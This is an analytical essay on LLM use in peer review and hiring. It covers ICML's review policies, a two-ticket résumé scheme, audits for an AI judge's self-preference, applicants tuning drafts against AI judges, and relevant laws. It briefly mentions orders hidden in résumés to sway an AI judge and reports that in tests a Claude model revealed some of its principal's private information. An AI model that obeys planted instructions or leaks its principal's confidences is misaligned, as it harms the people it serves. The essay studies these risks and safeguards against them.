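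ICML 2026 let authors bar reviewers from using LLMs on their papers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies. Policy A banned all use of LLMs in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or write the review. The conference matched papers whose authors insisted on Policy A with reviewers who had agreed to it. Those authors had to be willing to follow Policy A when reviewing other people's papers.

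The conference chose two policies because its reviewers disagreed. In a survey with only 74 responses, about 40% of respondents said that as reviewers they strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, about half would have required the ban. Asking each author is much closer to informed consent than a line in a vendor's terms of service, and authors could refuse AI without giving up their chance of acceptance.

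*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports that the conference found AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. The conference detected these reviews with hidden watermarks in the submitted papers, and a person checked every case. The organisers say the method may catch only the most careless use, so the 1% is a minimum. The conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban, which also punished any co-authors who had kept the rules.

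Policy A prevents self-preference in reviewing if everyone follows it. Policy B leaves the judgment to a person but doesn't stop that person from consulting the same model the author used. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they can't realistically enforce some parts of Policy B, such as the rule that reviewers use only LLMs that protect the paper's privacy.

### Unequal access to good models

The haulage company can't stop applicants from using AI, but it could give everyone the benefit of a good model. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes running each résumé through the employer's own LLM, scoring both versions and counting the higher score, so an applicant passes if either version, or "ticket", reaches the required score.

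Suppose Ruth's original résumé would fail. Let *q* be the chance that the version from her own chatbot also fails, and *h* the chance that the employer's version fails. If these chances are independent,

*P*(Ruth passes) = 1 − *q* × *h*

Ordinary screening has no employer's version, so her chance is 1 − *q*. The table compares two equally qualified applicants, one of whom has a better chatbot, assuming the employer's version fails half the time.

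| | Ordinary screening | Two tickets (*h* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant with the better chatbot (*q* = 0.4) | 60% | 80% |
| Applicant with the weaker chatbot (*q* = 0.8) | 20% | 60% |
| Gap | 40 points | 20 points |

The second ticket multiplies the gap by *h*, which is at most 1, so the gap can't widen. Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds for every résumé in their model and that qualified applicants in both groups are at least as likely to pass with the second ticket as without it.

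The proof assumes that an LLM replaces an applicant's style completely without changing the facts, so that the employer's version doesn't depend on which chatbot the applicant used. It also assumes that the two groups are equally qualified, and that the employer can keep the same required score without accepting unqualified people. This last assumption holds if the employer's LLM is no stronger than the best one applicants use. A stronger one might raise an unqualified applicant's score enough to pass.

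Keeping the required score fixed is the hardest condition for the haulage company to meet. If it can interview only ten people and the scheme helps more applicants pass, it has to raise the score, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 résumés from designers and project managers, with GPT-4o as the employer's model. In one test for a design job, half the applicants could also use GPT-4o and the other half had no LLM. The scheme raised the share of qualified applicants who passed from 22% to 38% and cut the gap between the groups from 27 percentage points to 1. For a project-management job, it raised the share only from 11% to 14% and cut the gap from 10 points to 5. It made little difference to the gap when the second group had GPT-4o-mini instead of no LLM, because GPT-4o-mini was nearly as good as GPT-4o.

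The software that scored these résumés compared their words with the job description and was not an LLM, so the experiment doesn't test self-preference. An AI judge's preference for its own model's prose might do less harm if every applicant had a version in that prose, but that would need testing. The scheme also does little about tuning. If Ruth submits the best of a hundred drafts, that draft keeps its inflated score, because the employer counts the higher of her two scores.

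An employer could keep rewriting each résumé and use the best score. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the number of rewrites grows, the advantage of a better chatbot shrinks towards zero, provided the employer's LLM is at least as strong as any applicant's. The two-ticket guarantee for the fixed score requires nearly the opposite condition, so an employer can't add more tickets and expect both guarantees to hold.

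### An audit for self-preference

The haulage company can check for favouritism before it buys a screening product. It could have the judge's model and another developer's model each polish the same 200 past applications, without adding or removing facts. The product would then compare the two versions of each application, in random order.

A judge with no preference would pick its own model's version about 100 times. Suppose it does so 130 times, or 65% of the time. The 95% margin of error is

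1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points. The true rate is therefore likely to be between about 58% and 72%, and chance alone is a poor explanation for the result.

The audit would prove that the judge prefers its own model's versions, at least for applications like these, but not that it is showing favouritism, because its model may write better. To find out, the company could show the same 200 pairs to recruiters who don't know which model wrote which version. At two minutes a pair, that would take one recruiter less than seven hours. If recruiters also picked the versions by the judge's model 64% of the time, the judge's preference would look like a reasonable opinion about quality, whereas a rate of 50% would be good evidence of bias.

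Checking the results with an unrelated AI judge would be cheaper than using recruiters, but the evidence would be weaker because both AI judges might tend to prefer the same writing. The new judge should not come from the developer of the second writing model, because it might favour that model's text.

The audit also needs the applicants' original versions. In the résumé experiment by Xu and colleagues, the largest effect was a preference for AI text over human text, which an audit comparing only two AI versions would miss. Many past applications may contain AI writing, so the company would have to use some from before chatbots were common or ask people to write new ones without AI.

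To find out how many people would lose an interview, the company should have the product score each version of an application separately and count the applicants who make the shortlist with one version but not the other. A 65% preference between the two versions doesn't measure how many interviews would be lost.

The direct cost is small. Even at the 25 cents that Baumann and colleagues paid to rewrite a whole scientific paper, rewriting 400 applications would cost $100. A company that wanted a margin of three points instead of 6.6 would need about 970 applications. It would also have to repeat the audit whenever the vendor changed the model, so the job suits vendors or large employers better than a haulage company with one vacancy.

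If an audit finds a bias, the remedies Xu and colleagues tried (an added instruction and a panel vote) can reduce it but may not remove it.

### Harder targets for tuning

An employer can choose a judge from a different model family than the chatbot most applicants use. This should reduce any bonus the judge gives to writing from its own family and make an applicant's private copy of the judge less exact. But it would leave much of the gain from tuning and do little for applicants who write without AI.

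The employer could also keep its choice of model secret, or pick one of several at random after applications close. Suppose there are four possible judges and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.65. If an applicant tunes a résumé on one of them, that model's errors have an average correlation of 0.74 with those of the judge the employer picks. Averaging all four models' scores raises the correlation to 0.86 but takes four times as many requests. Secrecy therefore makes tuning more expensive, but chatbot requests cost too little for this to deter a determined applicant.

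Hiding the scoring criteria keeps Ruth from aiming at the pass mark or learning that the company gives payroll experience twice the weight of a certificate. She can still find wording that the underlying model scores highly. In the experiment by Yang, Sha and colleagues, changing a judge's instructions did little to reduce the gains from tuning. Secrecy can also hurt honest applicants, who may leave out a relevant qualification because they don't know it matters. The company can mostly avoid this by publishing what the job requires and hiding only the weights and the pass mark.

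Employers can also reduce how much style affects the score. The haulage company could ask for years of payroll experience, software used and certificates in separate fields, and have the judge score only those. An applicant could still lie, but polished writing wouldn't raise their score. This would suit bookkeeping better than a job that requires good writing.

### Lost signals and repeated mistakes

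When letters no longer distinguish strong candidates from weak ones, the employer needs other evidence. The haulage company could give applicants a short payroll exercise and watch them do it. Applicants could then use AI only if the company allowed it, and the company would be judging their work rather than a description of it. A take-home exercise would be easier to arrange, but a chatbot could do it for the applicant.

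A half-hour exercise for all 300 applicants would take 150 hours of their time, mostly from people who won't get the job. If the company tests only the 20 people on its shortlist, it can correct high scores that applicants didn't deserve, but it can't find a good bookkeeper whom the software has already rejected. It could learn how often that happens by also testing 20 people chosen at random from those the software rejected. If they do as well as the shortlisted group, the screening adds little.

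Work samples also help when many employers use the same model. If each employer sets its own exercise, an applicant the model underrates gets separate chances to show what they can do. This helps only applicants who reach the exercise, so employers would need to fill part of the shortlist without the model, such as by lottery.

Human decisions can provide some independence too, but a manager who merely approves the software's ranking adds none. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions, usefully defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and training for the task, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. In Ruth's case, the reviewer would have to read her résumé as well as her score.

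People are also inconsistent judges. Jayaram and colleagues describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. Committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed about 35%. Human review doesn't guarantee accuracy, but people's mistakes may differ from the model's and from one another's, so an applicant is less likely to face the same mistake everywhere.

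### Divided loyalty and leaks

Better scoring doesn't resolve a conflict of interest. When Ruth and the haulage company negotiate her salary, each needs an agent that works only for them and can't see what the other side has confided. The vendor should keep the two sides' conversations in separate databases, run its two products through separate accounts with the model's developer, and limit which staff can open both. PAT's terms are a reasonable starting point because they cover training, deletion and staff access, but they don't cover what an agent may reveal while talking to the other side.

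Developers can also tell a model whom to serve when it meets another copy of itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. In one example, Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent, which may be another instance of Claude, acting for someone else. The other agent is not a principal, so Claude doesn't have to follow its instructions. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent their interests.

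Under this rule, two copies of one model can each be loyal to a different person. The rule treats the instance as the agent, which also best fits the lawyer's duties of confidence and candour. Under the constitution, Claude should also treat instructions inside documents as information, not commands. If Claude were the haulage company's judge, it should therefore not obey an order hidden in a résumé.

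The rule helps less if Ruth and the company both use a single instance, because both would then be its principals. A rule about loyalty also can't correct a preference for familiar prose that the model doesn't detect in itself. Training may not produce the behaviour that a document describes, as the constitution acknowledges. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 still revealed some of its principal's private information.

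The most direct safeguard for a vendor that sells both coaching and screening is a ban on doing both for the same vacancy, modelled on the rule for auditors. The vendor would lose some sales, and applicants would have fewer tools to choose from. Disclosure is a weaker substitute, since in some experiments human advisers gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. A jobs platform couldn't follow such a ban, so it would need separate agents for each side, strict limits on the data they share, and outside checks that it maintains both.

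### What hiring laws require

The European Union's AI Act classes software that analyses CVs or evaluates school exams as high-risk, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The duties for such systems cover areas such as risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. They were due to begin in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027.

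These duties concern the screening system, not the vendor's other customers. A vendor could treat self-preference as a risk it has to manage, and human oversight might catch some of the resulting mistakes. But the vendor could probably meet all four kinds of duty while selling Ruth help with her application for the same job.

In the United States, the rules depend largely on where the applicant lives. New York City requires yearly independent audits of automated hiring tools, but these check for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. Xu and colleagues point out that such safeguards don't address self-preference, which depends on who or what wrote the text and not on the applicant's demographic group. An audit could find equal selection rates for men and women even if the tool strongly favoured applicants who had used a particular chatbot.

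Colorado's law, signed in May 2026, replaces a broader AI law from 2024. It drops the earlier requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, employers must tell applicants when automated software will materially influence a decision about them. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain in plain language what part the software played and how to ask for more information, including the software's name, version and developer.

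A rejected applicant can also ask to correct factual errors in their data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right to correction doesn't cover scores or opinions. Ruth could use that right to correct a wrong date on her record, but not to demand a higher score for her prose.

Some of these duties could help with a shared system, even though none refers to a vendor that serves both sides. Developers must tell employers about known limitations, which could include a measured preference for their own model's text. They must also announce important updates, so an employer would know when to repeat an audit. But an applicant who learns the name of a screening product may still not learn which LLM it runs on. If the applicant finds out, the information comes too late for that vacancy but could help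 them tune their next application to the same LLM.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and applicants gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. Goodwin also reports that the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, so the rules may change again.

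### Matching safeguards to problems

The table lists the most suitable safeguards for each problem, whether or not the law requires them.

| Problem | Does it need a shared system? | Most suitable safeguards | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge favours its own model's text | Yes, at least a shared model or family | An audit, then a judge from another family | A preference for AI prose that many models share |
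| The judge favours AI text in general | No | Blind comparison with human recruiters; scoring facts instead of prose | Jobs where the writing matters |
| Applicants tune their drafts to the judge | No, but sharing makes it easier | No score for applicants to test against; a judge chosen at random; work samples | Mistakes that models have in common |
| Some applicants have better tools | No | Free tools for everyone; two tickets | Tuned drafts, and shortlists of a fixed length |
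| One side's secrets reach the other | No, but sharing adds routes | Separate accounts and databases; deletion; limits on staff access | What an agent reveals in conversation |
| Letters stop identifying strong candidates | No | Supervised work samples | The time they take, and people rejected before the exercise |
| Many employers reject the same person | No, only employers who use similar models | Each employer's own exercise; human review of some rejected applications | The cost of reviewing more people |
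| A vendor or agent owes loyalty to both sides | Yes | One agent for each side; no coaching and screening for the same vacancy | Platforms that have to deal with both sides |
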